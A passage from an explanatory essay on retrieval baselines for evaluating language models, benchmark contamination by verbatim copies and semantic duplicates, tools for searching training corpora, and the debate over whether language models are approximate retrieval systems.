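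The opposite objection is that learned embeddings make the baseline too strong, because some of the ability under test may already be in the similarity function. On the repeated Natural Questions, switching from TF-IDF to embeddings raised the baseline's score from 56.8% to 69.4%. A model that loses to such a baseline may therefore still understand language well.

These objections conflict, so no single similarity function can satisfy both. The best response is to run a weak and a strong baseline and report both scores. The weak baseline's score shows how well a program can do by matching words and copying, and the difference between the scores shows how much it gains by recognising paraphrases. A model that beats both has done more than recognise the question and return its stored answer, while one that scores between them may only be good at recognising questions.

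### A larger store

The choice of store can matter even more. *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering* (Liu, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) tested a retrieval system called RePAQ, which copies its answers from 65 million automatically generated question–answer pairs. RePAQ scored 47.3% on Natural Questions, compared with 26.7% for the baseline that copied from the 79,168 training questions. It also scored higher than T5-11B and two of the three systems that searched Wikipedia. RePAQ also reorders the best matches, so the larger store does not explain the whole difference.

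The same study sorted the new questions more finely. Some combined familiar names and phrases in a way that no single training question had, while others named a person or thing that the training questions never mentioned. The scores were:

| System | Question repeated | New combination | New name |
|---|---|---|---|
| RePAQ | 78.6 | 34.2 | 36.9 |
| T5-11B | 81.5 | 17.5 | 12.6 |
| BART | 76.3 | 5.9 | 3.4 |

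RePAQ, which only copies stored answers, did about two to three times as well as T5-11B on the questions that were supposed to require generalisation. These questions were new relative to the training set but not to RePAQ's store. *PAQ* (2021), which introduced the system, reports that 9% of test questions were in the store word for word. When RePAQ was right, the question it had found was a paraphrase of the test question 89% of the time. As with McDermott's table, the answers had been composed in advance.

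The most serious objection to retrieval baselines is that perhaps nobody knows all the text a model could be copying from. T5-11B was trained on much more than the Natural Questions training set, and the developers of many current models don't disclose their training data. Even a researcher who has the data may overlook semantic duplicates, which are worded differently from a test question but are enough to answer it. Beating a baseline with 79,168 pairs therefore shows only that a model can do more than copy from those pairs.

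The objection weakens good results more than bad ones. If copying from a small store matches the model, the model's score is weak evidence of anything more than copying, whatever else the model was trained on. If the model scores higher, researchers can enlarge the store and see whether it still does, but if the model was trained on much of the web, they can never be sure that the store is large enough.

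### Giving both programs the same examples

Several studies from 2026 avoid part of this problem with a narrower test. They retrieve a few solved examples similar to each test item and put them into the model's input. The baseline gets exactly the same examples and answers from them alone, usually by choosing the most common label among them. The comparison shows what the model adds to those examples, regardless of what else was in its training data.

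Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vote*, compared four open language models with a retrieval baseline on 19 tabular datasets. Each row holds facts about, say, a patient or a customer, and the task is to predict a category. For each row, the researchers retrieved the eight most similar labelled rows. A vote that gave closer neighbours more weight was right 85.50% of the time. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, was right 85.26% of the time, a difference that chance could easily explain. The other three models did significantly worse than the vote.

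The results depended on how many of the eight neighbours agreed, which the averages don't show. When no label had more than four votes, Gemma 3 27B beat the neighbours' vote by 3.6 percentage points. When five to seven neighbours agreed, the vote beat all four models, in one case by almost ten points, because the models overruled a correct majority more often than they corrected a wrong one. These were fairly small models working on tables, so stronger models might do better, especially on text.

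Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, used text. Their models had to sort political documents into categories with written definitions, for example by deciding whether a report from Pakistan described an assassination, a riot or some other violence. The score runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a program for finding the items in each category without mislabelling others. With the definitions alone, Mistral 7B scored 0.548 on the reports from Pakistan. With 20 similar labelled reports added to its input, it scored 0.774. To find out how much of the improvement was due to the neighbours' labels, the researchers calculated

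share recovered = (vote − model without examples) / (model with examples − model without examples)

The vote recovered 93% of the improvement on the reports from Pakistan and 75% on sentences from party manifestos. Counting labels would have done nearly as well as Mistral, so the rise from 0.548 to 0.774 does not by itself show that Mistral learned the categories from examples. As with the tables, the language models helped most where the leading labels had similar support.

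### Equal scores, different answers

It is tempting to conclude from such results that the model is itself taking a vote. But two programs that each get 60 questions out of 100 right may share all 60 or as few as 20, so equal scores cannot prove equal mechanisms. Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, compared individual answers as well as scores. They gave three language models and a nearest-neighbour vote the same examples and measured how often the answers matched, using Cohen's kappa:

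κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 if two programs always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. With ten examples per item, GPT-4o-mini and the vote compared as follows on three of the six tasks:

| Task | Vote, accuracy | GPT-4o-mini, accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics of news stories) | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
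| AuTexTification (detecting machine-written text) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| SST-2 (positive or negative film reviews) | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.44 |

The accuracies are nearly equal on the first two tasks, but the programs gave the same answers only on the news stories. On machine-written text they agreed little more often than chance, so GPT-4o-mini was clearly not taking a vote there. On film reviews it did far better than the vote. Its accuracy was 0.92 with one example and the same with thirty, which suggests that it could judge reviews without examples.

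Two programs that are usually right must usually agree, so even a kappa of 0.87 needs careful interpretation. On a task with four equally common topics, like AG News, programs with these accuracies and unrelated mistakes would have a kappa of about 0.72. The observed figure is higher, so their mistakes tended to coincide, but the same ambiguous stories could have misled both. The items that both programs get wrong are better evidence, because a model that repeatedly gives the same wrong label as the vote, when other wrong labels are available, is probably relying on the neighbours.

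A better test of how a model reaches its answers is to change the examples and see whether the answers change too. Mishra and colleagues swapped the labels for assassination and terrorism on the retrieved examples but left the texts and the written definitions unchanged. On the reports from Pakistan, Llama 3.3 70B's score against the correct labels fell from 0.806 to 0.430. The model largely followed the false labels even though its input included the correct definitions. On the manifestos the score fell only from 0.570 to 0.543, but there the swap affected just two of 49 categories. This is much stronger evidence that the model relies on neighbours than any similarity between scores, though it applies to examples in the model's input, not to what it remembers from training.

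### A test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In November 2026, *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues) made this kind of comparison with a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on a task that involved numbers instead of replies. When developers train a language model, they record a curve that shows how its errors decline. The forecaster sees the first 20% of the curve and the settings of the training run, and has to predict the rest of the curve.

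For each of 123 runs, the researchers retrieved the three runs with the most similar settings from a database of 1,726, leaving out close variants of the same experiment. They gave the complete curves of these neighbours to GPT-5.6 Sol and to two other forecasters. The first was a form of copying. It took the change in each neighbour's curve after the 20% point, averaged the three changes and added the result to the last value it could see. The second was FT-PFN, a specialised neural network that extends such curves and cannot read text. The skill score is

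skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of repeating the last visible value)

A perfect forecast therefore scores 1, and a forecast no better than a flat line scores 0.

| Forecaster | All runs | Pretraining | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-PFN with neighbours | 0.820 | 0.780 | 0.867 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with neighbours | 0.799 | 0.850 | 0.686 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without neighbours | 0.670 | 0.666 | 0.677 |
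| FT-PFN without neighbours | 0.623 | 0.625 | 0.620 |
| Copying the neighbours' changes | 0.597 | 0.722 | 0.297 |

Copying the neighbours produced about twice the error of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was given the same neighbours, and the difference is far too large to be luck. So the model did more with the neighbours than copy them. Part of its lead may come from the description of each run and the portion of its code that the model read and the copying program did not.

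The pretraining column shows why both programs need the same neighbours. Copying scored 0.722, while GPT-5.6 Sol without neighbours scored 0.666. A researcher who had given the neighbours only to the baseline would have found that copying beat the model, but only because the model lacked the information in them.

The fine-tuning column shows how a weak baseline can mislead. Copying scored only 0.297, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.686 would have looked impressive if copying had been the only comparison. But the neighbours raised FT-PFN's score from 0.620 to 0.867, while raising GPT-5.6 Sol's by less than 0.01. They contained a lot of useful information about these runs that neither the copying program nor GPT-5.6 Sol extracted.

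## When the training data may already contain the test

The baseline that matched BART copied from the 79,168 question-answer pairs in one training set. For a current language model, the baseline should copy from all of the model's training data. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data, trained OLMo 2 32B on about 3.2 billion documents, or about 40,000 for each of those pairs. Some of these documents may contain the test, which researchers call contamination.

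### Three ways to have the answer already

The training data can contain the answer to a test item in three forms. The simplest is a verbatim copy, though the layout may differ. For example, one question in MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions, is about what happens when a company extends its credit period from 30 to 60 days. A web page contains the same question with its four options and the correct answer.

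A paraphrase states the same task in different words or another language. For example, one exercise in MBPP, a test made up of short Python exercises, is to write a function that sorts a dictionary by value. A file in one model's training data contains that instruction in Chinese, followed by the code.

In the third form, the training data contain the same problem described differently. Another MBPP exercise is to find the largest amount by which 0s outnumber 1s in any stretch of a binary string. In "1000100", the best stretch is "000100", with five 0s and one 1, so the answer is 4. The training data contain an exercise to find the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list of integers. Replacing each 0 with 1 and each 1 with −1 turns the first problem into the second. The string becomes the list −1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, whose largest such sum is also 4.

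A semantic duplicate is a training item of the second or third kind. A program that has learned to solve it can also solve the test item. The training item may be harder than the test item. For example, a program that lists every element two lists share can also determine whether they share any. An easier item that covers only part of the test problem doesn't count.

Keeping a test secret prevents only some contamination. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, point out that a private medical test written from published case reports is already contaminated if the model was trained on those reports. *Soft contamination* notes that people can invent similar programming exercises independently, so training data can contain exercises like those in a test even if nobody leaked it.

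### Searching the web for exact copies

Verbatim copies are the easiest to find. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built an index of 46 terabytes of text, mostly from the web, and searched it for items from 24 tests. They cut each item into overlapping stretches of 50 characters and counted the item as contaminated if at least 80% of the stretches occurred somewhere in the text. These are the percentages of contaminated items for five tests:

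| Test | Filtered web text up to 2022 | One web crawl from January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 32.6 | 11.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 27.7 | 13.5 |
| MBPP (Python exercises) | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| HumanEval (Python exercises) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.0 | 10.0 |

The AIME figure represents only three of 30 questions, but it shows how a test can leak after publication. In the filtered text, 83% of the contaminated items appeared with the correct answer in the same form as in the test. Another 11% appeared without an answer, which would be little help to a program that copies.

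By this count, MBPP has almost no contamination. But the search misses reworded items, and Xu and colleagues warn that even a difference in capitalization can make it miss a match.

### Searching for the same problem

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for semantic duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3, a later open model from the Allen Institute. Their search had four steps:

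1. They took a random 1% of the text from the main stage of training and all the data from the later stages, about 260 gigabytes altogether, and turned each piece into an embedding.
2. They compared every test item with every piece by cosine similarity.
3. For each programming problem they took 100 close matches from each of five datasets, and a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each match was a duplicate.
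4. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, checked the pairs that the first had accepted.

Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition website. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one. The researchers call these figures lower bounds because they searched so little of the main training text and the first judge missed some duplicates. On 190 pairs that the researchers also judged themselves, it missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem.

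The judge also made the opposite mistake and accepted up to 5.5% of pairs that were not duplicates. These errors add up when one accepted match among many is enough to count a problem as duplicated. A judge that wrongly accepted 1% of pairs would find at least one false duplicate among 100 unrelated candidates 63% of the time. The second judge should have removed many of these errors, but the figures for the single closest match are safer. That match counted as a duplicate for 90% of MBPP problems and 28.4% of CodeForces problems.

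The researchers had a language model sort 2,350 of the duplicate pairs by form:

| Form of the duplicate | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded or translated, including into another programming language | 11.8% | 28.2% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Opposite problem with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

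The largest group on both tests consists of the same underlying problem presented differently. This is also the most debatable form of duplication, because a programming test is partly meant to measure the ability to notice that two different problems need the same algorithm.

Developers usually remove test items from training data with filters that look for shared strings of text. The filter described for GPT-3, for example, looks for a shared run of 13 words, and the one for GPT-4 looks for 50 shared characters. Spiesberger and colleagues applied seven filtering methods to the duplicates they had found. The best removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones. All seven together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. These rates are probably a little low because Olmo 3's developers had already filtered the data and may have removed the duplicates that were easiest to catch.

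The search also found that one dataset from the last stage of Olmo 3's training contained verbatim copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles. Olmo 3's developers had reported a ZebraLogic score for the model before they fixed this mistake. The score had risen from 18% to 28.4% in an earlier stage, where the researchers found no duplicates, and then to 32.9% in the stage with the copies. The researchers attribute the first rise to better reasoning and think the second probably came from training on the test.

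### Training on half a test

Finding duplicates doesn't show that they raise scores, so Spiesberger and colleagues measured their effect by fine-tuning Olmo 3, which means training the existing model further on a small set of examples. They split each test in half, fine-tuned the model on copies or duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items from both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied worked solutions for the training examples.

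The clearest results come from MuSR, whose items here were 250 murder mysteries with two suspects each. A program generates each story from a logical skeleton of clues, so the researchers could make a duplicate by generating a new story from the same skeleton. In the most altered version they also changed the clues about the innocent suspect without changing the verdict. The search had found nothing like these mysteries in Olmo 3's data. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the most altered duplicates for MuSR and the paraphrased ones for ZebraLogic:

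| Test | Training examples | Before | Seen half, after | Unseen half, after | Related test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3, 27.7 |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3, 29.8 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3, 49.2 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1, 49.5 |
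| ZebraLogic | Semantic duplicates | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1, 49.3 |

On MuSR, the model gained more than 20 points on both halves, whether it had trained on exact copies or on duplicates. On MBPP, training on exact copies mainly improved scores on the copied items, as one would expect from memorisation, while training on duplicates improved scores on both halves by a smaller amount. Paraphrased duplicates barely improved scores on ZebraLogic.

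Some of the MuSR gain came from the worked solutions. In a shorter run with exact copies, the model reached 87.1% when Opus 4.5 wrote the solutions and 82.5% when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini did.

To test whether any similar text would have helped as much, the researchers also fine-tuned the model on the non-duplicate training items closest to each test by embedding. Its score barely changed on MuSR and MBPP and fell to 22.9% on ZebraLogic. This control is weak for MuSR, because the closest items had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 and were not murder mysteries. It is fairer for MBPP, because real programming exercises resemble the test items. The model scored 48.8% on MBPP after training on similar items, and 53.6% on the unseen half after training on duplicates. Each figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

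### A realistic dose

Half a test is far more than a model would normally meet in such concentrated form, so Spiesberger and colleagues also estimated a natural dose. For MBPP, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of training items were duplicates, which gives

0.001 × 0.40 = 0.0004

or 4 duplicates of each test item per 10,000 training items. They mixed MuSR duplicates into 10,000 ordinary training examples at that rate, four for each of 125 mysteries, and trained three models on the mixture. After ten passes through the data, the models scored as follows on the 125 mysteries they had not trained on:

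| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

The duplicates added 10 to 11 points in each case. For Olmo 3, part of the difference came from the model trained without duplicates, whose score fell from 57.4% to 51.0% in the second half of training. Guessing between two suspects would give about 50%.

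That many duplicates per item is realistic for MBPP but not for MuSR, which had no duplicates in the data the researchers searched. Simple programming exercises are much more common on the web than murder mysteries built from logical outlines. The 500 mysteries in the mixture also made up 5% of the training examples. The experiment therefore shows that a few duplicates per item can raise a score, but it does not show how much the duplicates already in Olmo 3's data raised its scores on MBPP or CodeForces.

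### Between copying and general skill

The researchers call the result shallow generalisation. A model generalises shallowly when training on duplicates of some items in a test also improves its answers to the other items, but not to related tests. The gain on MuSR's unseen half did not come from copying, because the fine-tuning data did not pair those mysteries with their answers. But all 250 mysteries come from the same generator, and each depends on the means, motive and opportunity of two suspects. A model that learns to check these for each suspect has probably learned a method that works for the whole test but may be of little use elsewhere.

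There is good evidence, at least for MuSR, that the gains extend to unseen items from the same test, but much weaker evidence that they don't extend to related tests. The related test for MuSR was a set of detective stories on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, when guessing would give 24%. A model that barely beats guessing may not show a modest improvement. The related test for ZebraLogic consisted of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. MBPP had the best-matched related test, HumanEval, which also asks for short Python functions, and the HumanEval score rose from 55.3% to 67.0%. *Soft contamination*, an earlier draft of the study, suggests that the duplicates were varied enough to require some real generalisation.

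Even so, the MuSR result creates a problem for Lewis and colleagues' overlap split, which measures generalisation on items with no match in the training data. The unseen half of MuSR had no match in the fine-tuning data, yet the score on it rose by more than 20 points. A good score on unmatched items rules out copying those answers, but it may still depend on training with many items of the same kind.

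### What a top-match baseline misses

The ordinary retrieval baseline uses only the nearest neighbour. On CodeForces, that neighbour was a duplicate for 28.4% of problems, although the searched data contained a duplicate for 76%. For nearly half the problems, then, another item ranked above the duplicate. Using only the top match understates how often the corpus contains a duplicate, and searching only 1% of the main training text understates it further.

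A stronger baseline could take the top 100 matches and let a language model pick the duplicate, as the researchers did. But the baseline would then test more than copying, because a language model would be helping to find the stored solutions.

Finding the duplicate may not be enough either. For an MBPP exercise on the volume of a sphere, the search found this line in a program written in C or C++:

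return (4/3) * M_PI * pow(x, 3);

A baseline that copied the stored answer would fail because the test requires Python. The answer is also wrong, because dividing the whole number 4 by the whole number 3 in C and C++ gives 1, so the function returns a volume a quarter too small. A model that had learned from this example would still have to translate and correct it. Copying can therefore score lower than the share of problems with a duplicate, so researchers should report the two separately.

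### Tools that search a whole corpus

Comparing each test item with an entire corpus by embedding takes a lot of computation. Exact search takes much less, and it now works on trillions of tokens. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) indexed 5 trillion tokens with a suffix array, which lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of what follows it. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list, and the software can find them by repeatedly halving the range it searches, which takes about 42 steps for 5 trillion entries.

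The same index can serve as a copying baseline for predicting text. The program takes the longest ending of the text so far that occurs anywhere in the corpus and looks at what came next there:

probability of a token = (times that ending occurs followed by the token) / (times that ending occurs)

Looking up the preceding text in a large corpus can often predict what comes next, such as completing "educated at Tr" with "Trinity College". The researchers used a corpus of 360 billion tokens, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test texts. The lookup gave the actual next token a probability above one half for 47% of tokens in human writing, compared with 29% for a version that could use only the previous four tokens. It was good at finishing names and common phrases but bad at recalling facts, such as which name should come next. The result is therefore a baseline for how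 well copying from a corpus of this size can continue text fluently, but a much weaker guide to how many questions copying could answer.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model's response and searches the model's training data for possible sources. It finds the longest stretches of the response that occur word for word in the data and keeps those made of the least common words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, merges overlapping results and ranks the documents by how well their words match the whole exchange. For OLMo 2 32B, it searches all 4.6 trillion training tokens and takes about 4.5 seconds for an average response.

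In one example the model solved a competition problem that required counting the ways to choose four things from ten. OLMoTrace found the model's calculation, ending in 210, word for word in the training data. The match doesn't prove that the model copied the line, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the output.

Failing to find a match is not conclusive either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that when the variables in a longer piece of code are renamed, OLMoTrace often fails to rank the code's true source first. Renaming breaks the matching text into short fragments that also occur in many other documents.

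### When the data are closed

Researchers cannot run these searches on a closed model's secret training data. They can search open web text instead, but a match there shows only that the developers might have trained the model on that test item.

A model's output sometimes shows that it has probably seen the test before. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix bugs in real software. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported that every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. A long verbatim match is strong evidence that the model was exposed to the item, but a model that cannot produce one may still have trained on the item or a semantic duplicate of it.

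Statistical tests are meant to detect fainter signs. One method checks whether a model predicts test items more easily than similar items that cannot have been in its training data. Another adds a few items from the same test to the model's input. If the model then becomes less confident about the remaining items, it may have been trained on them. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three such methods on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. The first method worked well when the comparison items were of exactly the same kind as the test items, but gave false alarms when they were not. In one set of checks, the second method flagged every collection of text, including those the developers had held back from training.

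Some earlier successes of these methods may also be misleading. *Excess Separability* (2026) reports that, on several datasets used to evaluate these methods, a program can tell seen from unseen texts without using the model. The two groups of texts come from different periods, so they differ in topic and style.

Test makers can also publish new questions after a model's training has ended. This rules out verbatim copies in the training data, but shallow generalisation may still raise the score if the new questions follow an old pattern. A model with web access may also find the answers during the test. Angulo and colleagues therefore propose that anyone who publishes a score should state which kinds of contamination they have checked for, and write "unknown" where they cannot tell. For a closed model, they will often have to write "unknown" even for verbatim copies.

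## Whether a language model is itself a retrieval system

Searching the training data can turn up text that a language model may have copied. Some researchers argue that a language model is retrieving even when its training data contain no copy of the answer. On this view, it assembles likely answers from text it has stored inexactly, so it differs from a retrieval system only in degree.

### Approximate retrieval and stored programs

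The name for this view, "universal approximate retrieval", comes from Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University (Kambhampati, 2024, *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*). A database returns exactly what it stores, whereas a language model reconstructs a likely completion word by word. The model can so produce sentences that nobody has written, but it is not guaranteed to reproduce any particular answer in full. Kambhampati thinks this process explains both the models' apparent creativity and their invented facts.

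A correct answer by itself doesn't impress Kambhampati much. Job interviewers used to ask why manhole covers are round, and the first candidates had to work it out. Later candidates could learn the answer from collections of interview questions. Kambhampati suspected that GPT-4 was like the later candidates when it solved about 30% of the problems in Blocks World, where the task is to plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks. Its performance fell sharply when his group renamed the objects and actions.

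François Chollet, who created the Keras software library and the ARC series of reasoning tests, thinks that language models store something more general than text. He calls it a program template, meaning a memorised method that works for many inputs, as the method for solving ax + b = c works for any a, b and c. He accepts that models hold a great many of these templates. A model can also blend similar templates to handle problems close to those in its training data. But he has argued that a model cannot, by itself, build a new program for a kind of problem that is new to it. A pupil who knew only arithmetic would be building a new program if they worked out unaided how to solve ax + b = c.

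"Retrieval" can therefore mean quite different things, and each meaning leads to a different prediction:

| What the model retrieves | How it answers "347 + 702" | Where it should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answers | Returns 1,049 because the training data contain this sum | On any question whose answer is not in the data |
| Phrases | Writes digits that often follow similar sums | Wherever pieces that usually go together give the wrong result |
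| Templates | Puts the numbers into a memorised pattern for three-digit sums | On problems that fit no stored pattern |
| Procedures | Carries out a general method of addition | On problems that need a new method, or too many steps |

Kambhampati's description of word-by-word reconstruction is closest to retrieving phrases, while Chollet's covers retrieving templates and procedures. A model that retrieves a procedure is hard to distinguish from one that generalises. Under the earlier definition, a program fails to generalise only if it copies a whole stored answer, so a model that applies a stored method of addition to new numbers does generalise. People also recall a method they learned at school when they do long division.

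No result could count against the view that a language model is a retrieval system if its defenders can always reply that a successful model must have retrieved something, however abstract. Chollet avoids this problem by predicting that models will be unable to build a method they have not stored.

### What they say about reasoning models

Both men formed their views before reasoning models became common. These models write a long passage of intermediate text before answering, and developers train them on problems whose solutions a computer can check. The model attempts each problem several times, a program picks out the attempts that end in the right answer, and further training makes similar attempts more likely.

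Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, described training a model on a checker's verdicts as "iteratively compiling reasoning into retrieval". The checker does the reasoning, and training uses its verdicts to improve the model's guesses. The method works only if the model already gets some attempts right, since otherwise the checker has nothing to select. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 98% of their ordinary Blocks World problems, against 63% for the best earlier model, but they considered it undecided whether reasoning models had moved beyond approximate retrieval.

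In July 2026 Kambhampati still held the view as a working hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). He placed approximate retrieval "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He compared the intermediate text to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the words matter less than what they bring to mind.

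Several experiments support part of this. Kambhampati's laboratory replaced the correct intermediate text with incorrect or irrelevant text, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots sometimes worked as well as written steps. In another study, between 30% and 60% of the steps written by open reasoning models had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

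These results are good evidence that the text is not a reliable record of how the model reached its answer. They are much weaker evidence that the model was retrieving, because a model that computes its answer can also leave a misleading record. *State over Tokens* (2025) explains the text differently. Since the model runs afresh for each token, anything it needs to carry forward must be in the text so far. The tokens may therefore hold intermediate results in a form that does not match their English meaning. This explains misleading steps well but the dots less well, since a row of identical dots can record little except its length. The dots may have helped by giving the model more computation before it had to answer.

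Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects the retrieval view and told Quanta Magazine that the company's model reasons as a human would. He also said that some well-known failures came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. The researchers the magazine interviewed agreed that negative findings, especially those from smaller open models, may not apply to the newest models.

### Chollet's changing test

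Chollet's statements are easier to check because he builds tests around them. In ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few examples of one grid of coloured squares turning into another and must apply the same rule to a new grid. In January 2025, shortly after OpenAI's o3 did well on the test, Willison (2025) quoted Chollet as saying that a system that passes shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" and is not relying purely on memorised skill.

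Chollet had not changed his view of ordinary language models. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he credited the progress to "test-time adaptation", in which a system changes its own state to suit each new task. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) still maintained that large-scale pretraining, the main stage of training, had "plateaued on true generalization". *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) named the theme of the year as the "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly improves a program for the task in front of it. Chollet thus held that a fixed model retrieves, while a system that searches or adapts as it works may do more.

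In March 2026 Chollet launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. In Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, he said that models failed at the games because they were "reliant on memorization and retrieval" and had very little ability to recombine what they knew. Models did score very low at the time. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

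By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its reasoning between moves. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person tested. It wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the state of play.

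That is very close to what Chollet had said models could hardly do. OpenAI may have trained the model on many similar games, an objection Chollet anticipated in March when he said that solving the games the right way meant doing so without training on millions of them. But even heavy practice would not have taught the model the rules of these particular games, so it had to combine what it knew into a description that fitted each one. If this is retrieval, the retrieved parts are so general that Chollet's distinction between recalling a program and building one has largely disappeared.

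### Rejecting the lookup table

Millière and Buckner start with the null hypothesis that a language model is simply Block's machine. This follows Morgan's Canon, a rule from animal psychology that researchers should consider reflexes and simple conditioning before crediting an animal with thought.

They take the hypothesis seriously because neural networks can memorise a great deal. In one experiment, researchers labelled a huge number of items at random, so there was no rule to find, and the networks still learned the labels.

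Against this, Millière and Buckner cite tests in which researchers controlled all the training data. SCAN, for example, pairs commands such as "jump twice" with sequences of actions such as "JUMP JUMP". Its test commands combine familiar words in new ways or require longer action sequences than any in the training set. Early networks did badly on such tests, but many later ones reached good or perfect scores. Some had modified designs or extra training examples, while one standard network succeeded after training on a stream of different artificial tasks. The correct sequences were not in the training data, so these networks could not have looked them up. The results show what this type of network can learn, though not that any particular chatbot has learned it.

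The evidence from GPT-4 is weaker. Given one example of a text-based game and a description of a new task, GPT-4 wrote a working game 28% of the time, and 57% of the time when it could see error messages and try again. Millière and Buckner call this very tentative evidence that the model represents how objects in the game interact. Chollet could reply that the model adapted a template.

Limited storage is also a reason to expect training to produce more than a table. A model that must predict far more text than it can hold will often do better by encoding whatever generated the text. For example, the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 is easier to store as "the primes below 20, in order" than as separate numbers, and the rule also gives the next number, 19. At 16 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B has about 6.5 trillion bits in its parameters. Its 15 trillion training tokens contain roughly 60 trillion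 bits of information, assuming about four characters per token and one bit per character. Even if the model used its parameters for nothing else, it could hold only about a tenth of the text exactly.

Millière and Buckner also object to the common argument in this debate that a model cannot reason because it only predicts the next token, which they call the Redescription Fallacy. One could equally argue that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings. Kambhampati partly relies on such an argument when he writes that nothing in the training or use of language models suggests that they can reason in a principled way. His experiments support his view much better than this argument does.

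They conclude that language models are more than Block's machine, because they can flexibly blend patterns into new output. They add that confirming this requires studying the models' internal workings. The conclusion seems right, but it doesn't rule out approximate retrieval, since neither Kambhampati nor Chollet claims that a language model is an exact table, and both describe roughly this blending of stored patterns.

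### A language model with a store attached

The nearest-neighbour language model of Khandelwal and colleagues combines the two kinds of program, so it offers a way to measure what retrieval adds. It starts with an ordinary language model and works like this:

1. The researchers run the model over a collection of text, which may be its own training data. At each position they save the model's embedding of the preceding text, together with the token that came next.
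2. When the system has to continue a new text, the model produces an embedding of that text and its own probabilities for the next token.
3. The system finds the saved embeddings closest to the new one. The researchers used the nearest 1,024.
4. Each neighbour votes for the token that followed it. A neighbour at distance d gets a vote of e^(−d), so close neighbours count for much more. Dividing by the total turns the votes into probabilities.
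5. The system mixes the two sets of probabilities:

p(token) = λ × p_neighbours(token) + (1 − λ) × p_model(token)

The number λ sets how much weight the neighbours get. The best value was 0.25 when the store and the new text both came from Wikipedia.

Suppose the text so far is "Dickens is the author of". One neighbour at distance 1 continued with "Hard", and two at distance 2 continued with "Bleak". Their votes total 0.37 for "Hard" and 0.27 for "Bleak". Dividing by the sum of the votes gives probabilities of 0.58 and 0.42. If the model alone gives "Hard" a probability of 0.08, the mixture gives it 0.25 × 0.58 + 0.75 × 0.08, or about 0.20.

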